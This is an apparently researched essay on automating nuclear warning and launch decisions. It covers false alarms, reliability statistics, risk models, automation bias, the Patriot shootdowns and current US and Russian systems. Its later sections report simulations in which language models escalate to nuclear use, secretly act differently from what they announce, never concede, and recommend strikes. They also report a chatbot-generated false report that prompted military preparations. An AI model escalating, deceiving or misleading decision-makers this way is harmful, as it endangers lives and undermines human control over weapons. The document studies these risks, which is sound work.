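In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for 36 hours. Hayes counts six errors, including a missing label, a muddled schedule, a handling crew that skipped its checklist and a navigator who inspected only missiles without warheads. If each check had independently missed one mistake in a hundred, all six would have failed together once in a trillion times. The checks were evidently not independent. The same lax habits had weakened all of them, just as a shared fault can weaken two sensors.

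This was a failure in handling weapons, and staff at the warning centres may follow procedures more strictly. Still, it counts against the idea that a long safe record and many layers of checking are enough.

The two schools disagree much less about automatic launch than about the existing system. The high-reliability case depends on people who notice errors and have time to correct them. An automatic system removes those people, and one that fires before the enemy's warheads land also removes most of the time available for correction. Someone who thinks Sagan is too pessimistic about the existing system therefore has no particular reason to trust an automatic one.

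### Software that nobody can test in a war

Programmers find many of their mistakes only when people start using the software for real. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, examined whether the computers in nuclear command systems could do what governments expected of them. He argued that nobody can fully test these computers under the conditions they were built for, because that would require a nuclear war. Engineers can simulate an attack, but a simulation includes only what its designers thought of.

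The software engineer David Parnas had made the same argument about missile defence. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the computing for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Parnas said large programs never work properly the first time people use them for real, and that a war lasting half an hour would leave no time to fix them. That August, Neumann (1985), who edited an online forum on computer risks, listed Parnas among the contributors, along with an item headed "Can a Computer Declare War?"

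One reply is that warning systems get far more practice than missile defences. Other countries test missiles regularly, and Marsh says NORAD treated each launch as an unknown threat until it worked out where the missile would land, even if intelligence had identified it as a test. The system has therefore detected single missiles on normal days many times.

An attack would be quite different. Ashton Carter (1985) mentioned the fear that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions could disable most communications and computers, and wrote that an "ineradicable residue of uncertainty" would remain however good the equipment was. Hart and Goldwater raised another untested case, a real attack preceded by false data. They accepted that the controllers had dealt well with false data in June 1980, but wondered whether the same people could have recognised such an attack.

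Borning's argument fits two cases. In 1983, sunlight set off a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system in a way the software's designers had not foreseen. NORAD's program also failed to catch the June 1980 fault when it recurred.

A government could run an automatic launch system for some years with no missiles attached and count how often it would have fired. This test would be useful and inexpensive, but it could prove only a modest level of safety. If the system made no errors, the highest error rate that remained plausible (at the usual 95% confidence level) would be about three divided by the length of the test. Twenty years without an error would still be consistent with a wrongful launch roughly every seven years. To show that the system would launch wrongly less than once in 10,000 years, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 years without an error. Running a hundred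 copies side by side would not shorten the test, because they would all receive the same data.

Engineers who accept this limit usually conclude that the most critical systems should be simple enough to check by other means. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* recommends using as little software as possible where more dependable hardware can do the job, and ruling out "unassurable technologies like AI". It says that American nuclear command systems have been highly reliable, and warns that the Pentagon could lose that reliability by making them more complicated.

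### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of inadvertent nuclear war, meaning a war that starts because one side wrongly believes it is under attack, from alarm counts. According to Marsh, the mathematician Bernard Bereanu modelled the American and Soviet systems in the early 1980s as a single automatic loop, in which a false alarm on one side triggers a launch, the other side's sensors detect it, and that side launches too. Marsh objected that people had to approve every step and that separate computers handled warning and launch. She was right about the system of 1985, but Bereanu's model fairly describes two automatic systems facing each other. Each country then depends on the other's engineering as well as its own, so if each machine made a fatal error once in 100 years, there would be a war about once in 50 years.

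Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) argued in *Accidental Nuclear War* that short missile flight times would leave leaders almost no time to decide, so both superpowers would have to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's figures, they concluded that a lengthy crisis would carry a roughly 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

In their model a false alarm becomes dangerous when officers fail to resolve it before the leader's time runs out. Barrett and colleagues later adopted the same assumption about how long this takes, and express it as:

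P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

Here w is the time available for a decision and y is the average time officers need to resolve an alarm. The probability of a delay falls quickly as its length increases, so small changes in w have a large effect. For example, if y is 3.5 minutes and possible threats arrive at the American rate for 1983, a 30-day crisis would produce 21 of them. If they all looked like land-based missiles, the president would have about 20 minutes to decide, and the chance of at least one alarm lasting longer than that would be around 6%. If they all looked like submarine-launched missiles, the president would have about three minutes, and roughly eight alarms would last longer.

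The result therefore depends mostly on which kind of attack the false alarms resemble, and nobody has published that. The decision times are Wallace and colleagues' best guesses.

Marsh had already criticised an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. NORAD settled these conferences routinely, and none of the 659 it held from 1981 to 1983 led to a threat assessment conference. Wallace and colleagues could answer that officers would behave differently in a crisis, which is plausible but can't be checked with peacetime data. Their 50% figure is also only the chance of a sufficiently bad alarm once a crisis has begun. It does not include the chance of the crisis itself, or the chance that a leader would decide to wait.

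Barrett and colleagues tried to include both. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a given failure. In their tree, a war can start in three ways:

- A serious false alarm reaches the leaders, and they launch.
- During a crisis, officers fail to resolve a lesser alarm in time, and the leaders launch.
- The leaders mistake a nuclear terrorist attack for an attack by the other country, and launch.

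Barrett and colleagues' model assumes that alarms arrive at random, at the American rates for 1977–1983, and that Russia's system is equivalent to the American one. The most likely value for the annual probability of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis is set at 2%, and such a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, the computer drew 10,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. Barrett and colleagues ran the model once assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and once assuming that they would believe it only in a crisis.

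| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both sides keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both sides lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Terrorism contributed little compared with ordinary false alarms. Moving the submarines helped a great deal, because it gave leaders more time.

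Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single number. This is good advice because the most important inputs have almost no data behind them. No leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so they use a standard formula for events that have not yet happened. After n opportunities and no failures, it gives an average failure probability of 1/(n + 2). For leaders in calm times they count one opportunity, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which makes the average chance of a launch one in three. For leaders in a crisis they count none, which makes it one in two. Both figures reflect ignorance, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

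The 1995 case is also doubtful, since Podvig no longer thinks President Yeltsin used his nuclear suitcase during the alarm. Removing the case would raise the model's estimated chance of a launch in calm times from a third to a half, so leaders would appear more dangerous because one alarm had turned out to be less serious.

The same formula has an odd effect on the false alarms themselves. It also supplies the chance that a serious alarm reaches the leaders. If there have been r such alarms a year for T years, and none has reached them, the annual risk in calm times is roughly:

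r × 1/(rT + 2) × 1/3 ≈ 1/(3T)

The alarm rate r almost cancels out of the calm-time estimate. With the 37 years that Barrett and colleagues used, the estimate is about 0.9% a year whether alarms are common or fairly rare. They noticed this effect and reported that cutting the false-alarm rate reduced the estimated risk by less than one would expect. The calm-time estimate therefore depends much more on the number of years without a war than on the warning system.

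Other estimates are similar. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, considered crises, accidents and conventional wars together, and put the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, or at least 1% a year. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, had earlier suggested about 1% a year from all causes. Hellman's estimate is weaker corroboration than it appears, because Barrett and colleagues took their probability of a crisis from him. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that even an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would improve the debate. This is a reasonable argument, because a probability of 1% a year means expecting a war within a century, while 0.01% means expecting one within ten thousand years. But Barrett and colleagues' ranges are wider than a factor of ten.

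Barrett's later RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, turns to scenarios, including one that involves Russia's Dead Hand. This may be a better use of a fault tree, because it can show which safeguards a sequence of events would have to defeat, even if nobody can say how often that sequence will occur.

### Whether the caught errors show safety or luck

In a 1980 memo quoted by TIME, Harold Brown told President Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. The evidence for this was that people had caught every error until then, and they have caught every known false alarm since. It is unclear how much this record proves.

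Fifty years without an inadvertent nuclear war is limited evidence about the yearly risk. If the risk were 2% a year, the mean estimate of Barrett and colleagues, the chance of getting through 50 years without such a war would be 36%. If the risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 95%. Half a century of peace is therefore 2.6 times as likely under the lower figure, which should make us somewhat more optimistic but would not change the mind of anyone with a good reason to believe the higher one. The record does rule out very high risks, since at 10% a year the chance of lasting 50 years would be about 0.5%.

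The number of errors caught is not much more helpful. In NORAD's series, officers correctly rejected all six alarms that led to threat assessment conferences, but that record is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Counting all 999 possible threats would make the officers' record look far better, but most of those were probably easy to judge and so provide little evidence of how officers would handle hard cases.

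The details of each case are more informative than the totals. The direct sensor data that exposed the error of June 1980 would very likely have exposed it on most other nights too, because the designers had provided a second source of information and the staff knew how to use it. The timing of the alarms, by contrast, was luck. Wright notes that low tension between the superpowers made officers sceptical in November 1979, when the simulated attack appeared.

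All six alarms came in years without a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, so we cannot tell from them how well the checks work when officers expect an attack. The best evidence on that is the Moorestown radar alarm of October 1962. According to Hayes's summary of Sagan, the other radars that should have checked the report were not working, and nobody had warned the operators that a satellite was about to pass over. NORAD learned that the alarm was false only when nothing exploded in Florida. An automatic system built to launch before impact would have fired by then.

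## Whether automatic threats deter and operators question machines

Defenders of automatic systems argue that one might be worth having, even if it fired by mistake on rare occasions, if it prevented wars. That argument depends on how an enemy reacts to a threat that no person controls. The case for a semi-automatic system depends on whether the person left in charge will doubt the machine when it is wrong. Researchers have studied both questions with surveys, laboratory experiments and simulated crises, but never in a real nuclear crisis.

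### Why giving up control can strengthen a threat

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His "doomsday machine" was a device deep underground that could kill everyone on Earth, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine met the first three criteria better than any real weapon, but he rejected it because nobody could control it once it was running and a single failure would kill everyone.

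The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the theory behind less extreme versions. If two countries can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat is suicidal, so the enemy has good reason to doubt the threat. Schelling argued that a state can do something that makes war more likely, instead of threatening to start one on purpose, and leave the enemy to choose whether to keep running the risk.

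*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells two of his illustrations. A climber roped to another cannot credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, one driver can throw his steering wheel out of the window. Switching on an automatic launch system is like throwing out the wheel. The tactic works only if the opponent knows about it, so a secret system like Perimeter could not have worked this way.

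A little algebra shows what the machine adds. Say a state loses V by giving in to a threat and L if a nuclear weapon hits it. Let q be the chance of a launch if it defies the threat, and a the chance of a launch by accident even if it complies. Defiance then has an expected cost of qL, and compliance costs V + aL. Giving in makes sense when:

(q − a) × L > V

Handing the launch to a machine raises q, the chance that the threat is carried out, because nobody can back out at the last moment. But a machine that can misfire also raises a, the chance of an accidental launch, which weakens the threat because complying protects the target less. This doesn't apply if the target expects that complying would end the crisis and that somebody would then switch the machine off.

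### The case for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 two American nuclear strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed its own Dead Hand. They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could cut the warning of an attack so short that the command system would be destroyed before the president had decided how to respond. An enemy who expected that might be tempted to strike. Lowther and McGiffin therefore proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which would make retaliation certain and so remove the temptation.

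Even if they are right about the time, that doesn't mean a machine should make the decision. Short warning is a reason to want a way to order a launch after the president is dead. Commanders given authority in advance can issue that order, as American commanders could for decades of the Cold War, and command rockets can transmit it. A machine is better only if the people holding that authority might also be dead, or might refuse. American submarines at sea make it unlikely that they would all be dead. The case for a machine is stronger in a country with a small arsenal and no secure way to retaliate, which Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also discuss in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

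Very few scholars support automating the launch itself. Critics point out that a learning system needs examples, and there has never been a nuclear exchange to supply them. Its output would also depend on the data its operators chose to give it. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets gave it mostly information that fitted what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how serious that scare was.

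Another objection is that automatic systems can do harm too quickly for people to stop it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped around a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before people could step in. The market recovered, but a bombed city could not recover in the same way. A hacker could also use an automatic launch system to start a war between two other countries, or disable the retaliation its owners were relying on.

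Even scholars who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces mostly don't support letting it decide to launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, for example, think AI could improve early warning and help verify arms control agreements, but insist that a person choose the targets and decide on any use of the weapons.

### Three experiments on British respondents

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for defence, to guarantee a response to a nuclear attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an aggressor could use automation too. A country could invade a neighbour, switch on an automatic retaliation system, and dare anyone to interfere.

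Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and members of parliament in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), published in *International Organization*. They asked respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft acting against his forces. In one version, he keeps the decision for himself. In the other, he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if the early warning system detects a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

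Respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to launch one by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said whether Britain should join in crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions before collecting the data, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
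|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Comparison | Between people who read different versions | Between people who read different versions | Each MP read both, in random order |
| Story says a computer, not Putin, makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of automation on belief that Russia would launch if defied | Up 12.3 points | Up | None; about 39% either way |
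| Effect on support for defying Russia | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on expected accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant effect |

In the first sample, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the others. But between 42% and 47% still supported using missiles or aircraft, depending on the version they read. The 2025 preprint includes a comparison with a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the nuclear threat explicit reduced support from 54% to 45%. Mentioning nuclear weapons therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as automating the threat.

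Schwartz and Horowitz theorize that automation makes a threat more believable, and that people give in because they believe it. Members of the public did find the automated threat more believable, though in the second sample this did not clearly make them more willing to yield. The MPs, who are closest to the people who would make the decision, became more willing to yield without finding the threat any more believable, so greater belief in the threat does not explain their response.

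Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, but only as possibilities. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it easier to justify retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are reasonable, and the second was already part of their theory. The result is also rather fragile. Its p-value is about .02, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 50. A common correction for testing three outcomes would require about one in 60, which the result narrowly misses.

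In the first sample, automation raised the expected danger of defying Putin by 12.3 points, but it raised the expected danger of an accident by slightly more. In the formula above, q − a therefore hardly changes, so giving in reduces the expected danger by about as much as it would without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may itself encourage a target to yield, but a target that thinks it through should yield for this reason only if doing so gets the machine switched off.

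MPs expected no more accidents from the computer than from Putin. This seems too trusting given the record of false alarms, because the imagined machine would launch on early warning data alone. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have assumed that a country would test such a system thoroughly before deploying it.

The experiments give modest evidence that an automatic threat can frighten a target early in a crisis. They don't test Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, because nobody in the story was considering a nuclear attack on Russia. The story also removes a real coercer's hardest problem, which is proving that the system exists and is on. The respondents risked nothing by their answers. A prime minister would have allies, a cabinet and several days of argument, any of which could matter more than a nine-point shift.

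### What people do when the machine is wrong

A semi-automatic system keeps a person involved to catch the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can defeat this safeguard. People may overlook a problem because the machine has not reported it, or act on a false report despite contrary evidence.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using it caught the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

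Trained professional pilots made mistakes similar to the students'. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator with automated displays and missed roughly 55% of the failures that the automation did not announce. The simulator also gave a false engine fire warning, with no other sign of fire, and every pilot who received it shut down the engine. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.

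That last finding is troubling for nuclear warning because dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, assumes that officers will look at the second sensor and report what it shows. An officer who recalled a confirmation that never came, as pilots did, would in effect be relying on one sensor. Warning centres do have several people on the line at once, which should make such an error harder to sustain.

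Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported a much larger test in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) similarly said that AI in nuclear command could be most destabilising early on, before its users had learned when to rely on it.

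Experience with a bad system can make operators more willing to question it. Petrov, for instance, distrusted the Soviet satellites because he knew their faults. This suggests a trade-off, since a more reliable warning system raises fewer false alarms but gives its operators less reason to doubt the ones it does raise, and less practice at doubting them. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre have argued in War on the Rocks that having people in the loop is therefore not enough.

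### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military case comes from the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers classify radar tracks and can fire at incoming missiles with very little human involvement. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

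The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. Its criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

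After the first shootdown, the Army tightened its procedures, and crews began to keep their launchers on standby. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the second happened anyway. The computer showed a ballistic missile, and an officer told the crew to bring the launchers to "ready". He meant them only to prepare, but the fire-control computer was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as launchers were available. Nobody had decided to shoot, even though the system is semi-automatic by the usual definition because a person had to act before the launch.

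Something like this could happen in a nuclear system that a person must unlock in a crisis. Requiring a person to unlock it protects against a machine acting entirely by itself, but much less so if that person thinks of unlocking it as a precaution.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among roughly 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. It engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even a very small error rate was enough to cause deaths. The imbalance between opportunities for false alarms and real attacks is far greater in nuclear warning.

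Trusting machines less would not prevent every error, because a person who expects an attack can misread good data as easily as accept bad data. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. They had been in a gun battle with Iranian boats minutes earlier.

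Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays a CNN account of an incident that spring at US Special Operations Command. An analyst used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to produce a report that falsely said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces had begun preparing to intercept the ship before the matter ended. Biddle's suggestion that this could have led to human extinction overstates what the events support. Still, the incident shows military staff acting on a machine's mistake, even though the machine was not connected to a weapon. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry about this indirect route to nuclear war, in which AI reinforces leaders' blind spots and overwhelms them with information.

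### Crisis simulations with language models

Language models are general, unlike the other systems in this history. A warning computer counts missiles, and Perimeter's sensors register explosions. Neither can bluff, weigh a reputation or offer a compromise. A language model can attempt all three, so researchers can give it the president's role in a simulation instead of the radar's. They can use these simulations to study whether broader competence would make a machine a safer judge of when to launch, but they can learn little from them about how a narrow system fails.

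In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

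At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. The one exception was apparently a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Models threatened strategic attacks, which are aimed at the enemy's homeland, in 76% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

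Nuclear threats did not work well either. The opponent stepped down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves, and the rate fell to 18% once a side had used tactical weapons. The opponent escalated more often than it stepped down. These results count against the theory that a believable threat makes an enemy back down. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's threats as highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

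GPT-5.2's behavior changed more than the other models' when games had a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against them, mostly because it held back while they advanced. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. An evaluator who tested it only in open-ended games would have underestimated how far it could escalate.

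Payne also programmed accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's chosen move with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a very dangerous but lesser step, and an accident turned it into all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. As in real nuclear forces, small faults did the most damage when the players had already escalated close to all-out war.

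This escalation may come partly from the game rather than the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two AI players in a border dispute between nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even when one side received extra tactical weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told the side with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times, and their players could write any move instead of picking from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. But their result is consistent with the effect of Payne's deadlines, since the instruction and the deadlines both gave a player a reason to treat compromise as defeat.

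*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models each answered every version of the scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

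The models were much more cautious than Payne's players. They recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of responses, and a nuclear threat or use in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. Part of the gap is arithmetic. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, then the chance of at least one in a game would be:

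1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

That is half of what Payne found, so the repeated provocation and the need to win probably explain much of the difference. But a crisis involves a sequence of decisions, so a risk that looks small in one answer adds up.

Inconsistency is a bigger worry for anyone who would automate a decision. All five runs of the same escalation question gave the same answer only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, one run recommended a nuclear option and another did not. The order of the options changed between runs, but this had little effect on the overall pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 42% of questions. NORAD's engineers had a hard time finding a faulty chip that turned zeros into 2s at random, whereas these models give varying answers even when they are working normally.

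Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation questions but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, so consistency would not be enough either. In otherwise identical situations, the models' average share of nuclear threats and uses was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this difference bias, since real states have different nuclear doctrines.

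A smaller change, such as the language used, can have a larger effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models, which were told that they were advising the only nuclear power in a contest and that their leaders expected to win. In a scenario where their side was certain to win without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Instructing it to do all its reasoning in English raised the 40% to 93%. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario. In Payne's games, the same model had stopped short of choosing all-out war even when it faced defeat, but the enemy in those games could retaliate.

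Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as good news. In a simulated world of eight countries, they asked a small model to write down ideas for de-escalation before each move, and its average escalation score fell by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their remedy is easy to apply and worth using, but they tested only one model, and a careless user can worsen a model's behavior with a change as small as the fifty words that improved it. A model advising a real government would also be reading the words of frightened officials instead of a prompt chosen by a researcher.

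Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues want language models to make nuclear decisions, and Scale AI's public announcement of the benchmark, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), takes the same position. Payne thinks simulations could help explore how crises unfold once researchers know where the models resemble people and where they don't. Researchers have barely begun this comparison. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and newer models have already replaced several of the models that both studies used.

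Games with human players also need calibrating. League and Dawson note that players are strongly biased towards acting, and that most wargames are run too few times to separate a pattern from chance. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a set of games played by military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could hack the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. No government has launched a nuclear attack since 1945, despite several crises that might have led to one.

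The rates in these studies are therefore poor forecasts of what leaders would do. Differences between two versions of the same test are better evidence, because both versions share the same artificial setting. In such comparisons, a deadline made GPT-5.2 more violent, and a fallible aid made students miss what they would otherwise have seen. The most useful comparison for a semi-automatic launch system, which none of these experiments made, would give the same false alarm to two groups of trained crews, one that had learned to trust its equipment and one that had learned to doubt it.

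## What nuclear states automate now and what they have promised

Language models have taken the role of president only in experiments. The automation that nuclear forces use every day is mostly older and much narrower. It detects missiles, merges data from different sensors and carries messages, so it works before and after the decision to launch. No government has said that a computer may make that decision, although a North Korean law uses wording that comes close.

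### American automation, step by step

The American command system has more than 250 components, from satellites to telephone lines. The armed services added them piece by piece over decades, according to Cortino and Murphy. In the table, "in service" means that officials or specialists describe the equipment as working now, and "reported" means that the evidence comes from journalism.

| Step | In service | Planned or in development | Reported |
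|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Six infrared satellites, plus ground radars | Six new satellites; machine learning to remove false tracks | AI that predicts a launch before it happens |
| Merging of sensor data | Space Command's data-fusion system | More kinds of sensor; AI that links satellite, radar and intelligence data | Nothing specific |
| Decision support | AI for data analysis at Strategic Command, for unstated purposes | "Advanced decision support technology" | AI that helps choose what to sabotage or strike before a launch |
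| Transmission of orders | Cables, radio, satellites and command aircraft | New aircraft and satellites; internet-like networks | Nothing specific |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that, at the first step, equipment detects and tracks possible missiles semi-automatically and people interpret the result. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In November 2026, Agahi was still describing what the software could do "if successful".

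US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that merges their data, while Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* describes this division. In his answers, which he gave before he took over Strategic Command, Correll promised rigorous oversight of certification and end-to-end testing. His promise is welcome because the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both arose between the sensors and the command posts.

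Correll also wants to add "non-traditional" sensors, arguing that a wider range of sources would make warnings more accurate. It could, provided the new sensors fail for different reasons from the old ones. But more sensors also produce more conflicting reports, as Ashton Carter warned in 1987.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. This would change officers' work more than a better radar would, because an officer can check a radar track against a satellite image, but a pattern that people could not see for themselves is much harder to check.

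The evidence on decision support is vague. In March 2026 Correll told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to Strategic Command's mission. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this as a sign of rapid integration. But the command has six responsibilities, including electromagnetic warfare, and Correll does not specify in the quoted passage which of them use AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to conventional planning, intelligence and office work. They mention that work continues on the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

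The two accounts are compatible if the military mostly uses AI in systems adjacent to nuclear command but not yet in nuclear command itself. That may change. Kimball notes that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, so software bought for a conventional war could shape what a president hears about a nuclear one.

Transmission is the most automated step and the least controversial. No published plan would remove the president or the launch crews from it. The Navy expects a new command aircraft for its submarines in the late 2020s, and the Air Force expects a new airborne command centre in the mid to late 2030s. Cortino and Murphy worry more about the move to internet-like networks, which engineers may not have tested for every kind of wartime damage.

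*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 New Republic article based on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, reports that the military is building AI into systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch missiles. Action at that stage, which officials call "left of launch", can be a cyberattack, sabotage or an air strike on the missiles.

Dual phenomenology could not protect against a false prediction, because before a launch there is no plume for a satellite to detect and no missile for a radar to track. The prediction would have to rely on evidence of preparations, which can look much like an exercise. The Soviet VRYAN program, which estimated the risk of an American first strike, had the same weakness. The article does not establish how far the American work has gone.

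### Russia, China and the other nuclear states

Russia has replaced the Oko satellites with a newer infrared system, whose first satellite it launched in 2015. Perimeter is apparently still in operation. In May 2026 Russia told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, and called this approach "an immutable constant". A semi-automatic Perimeter would fit that statement, since its duty crew would supply the human judgment.

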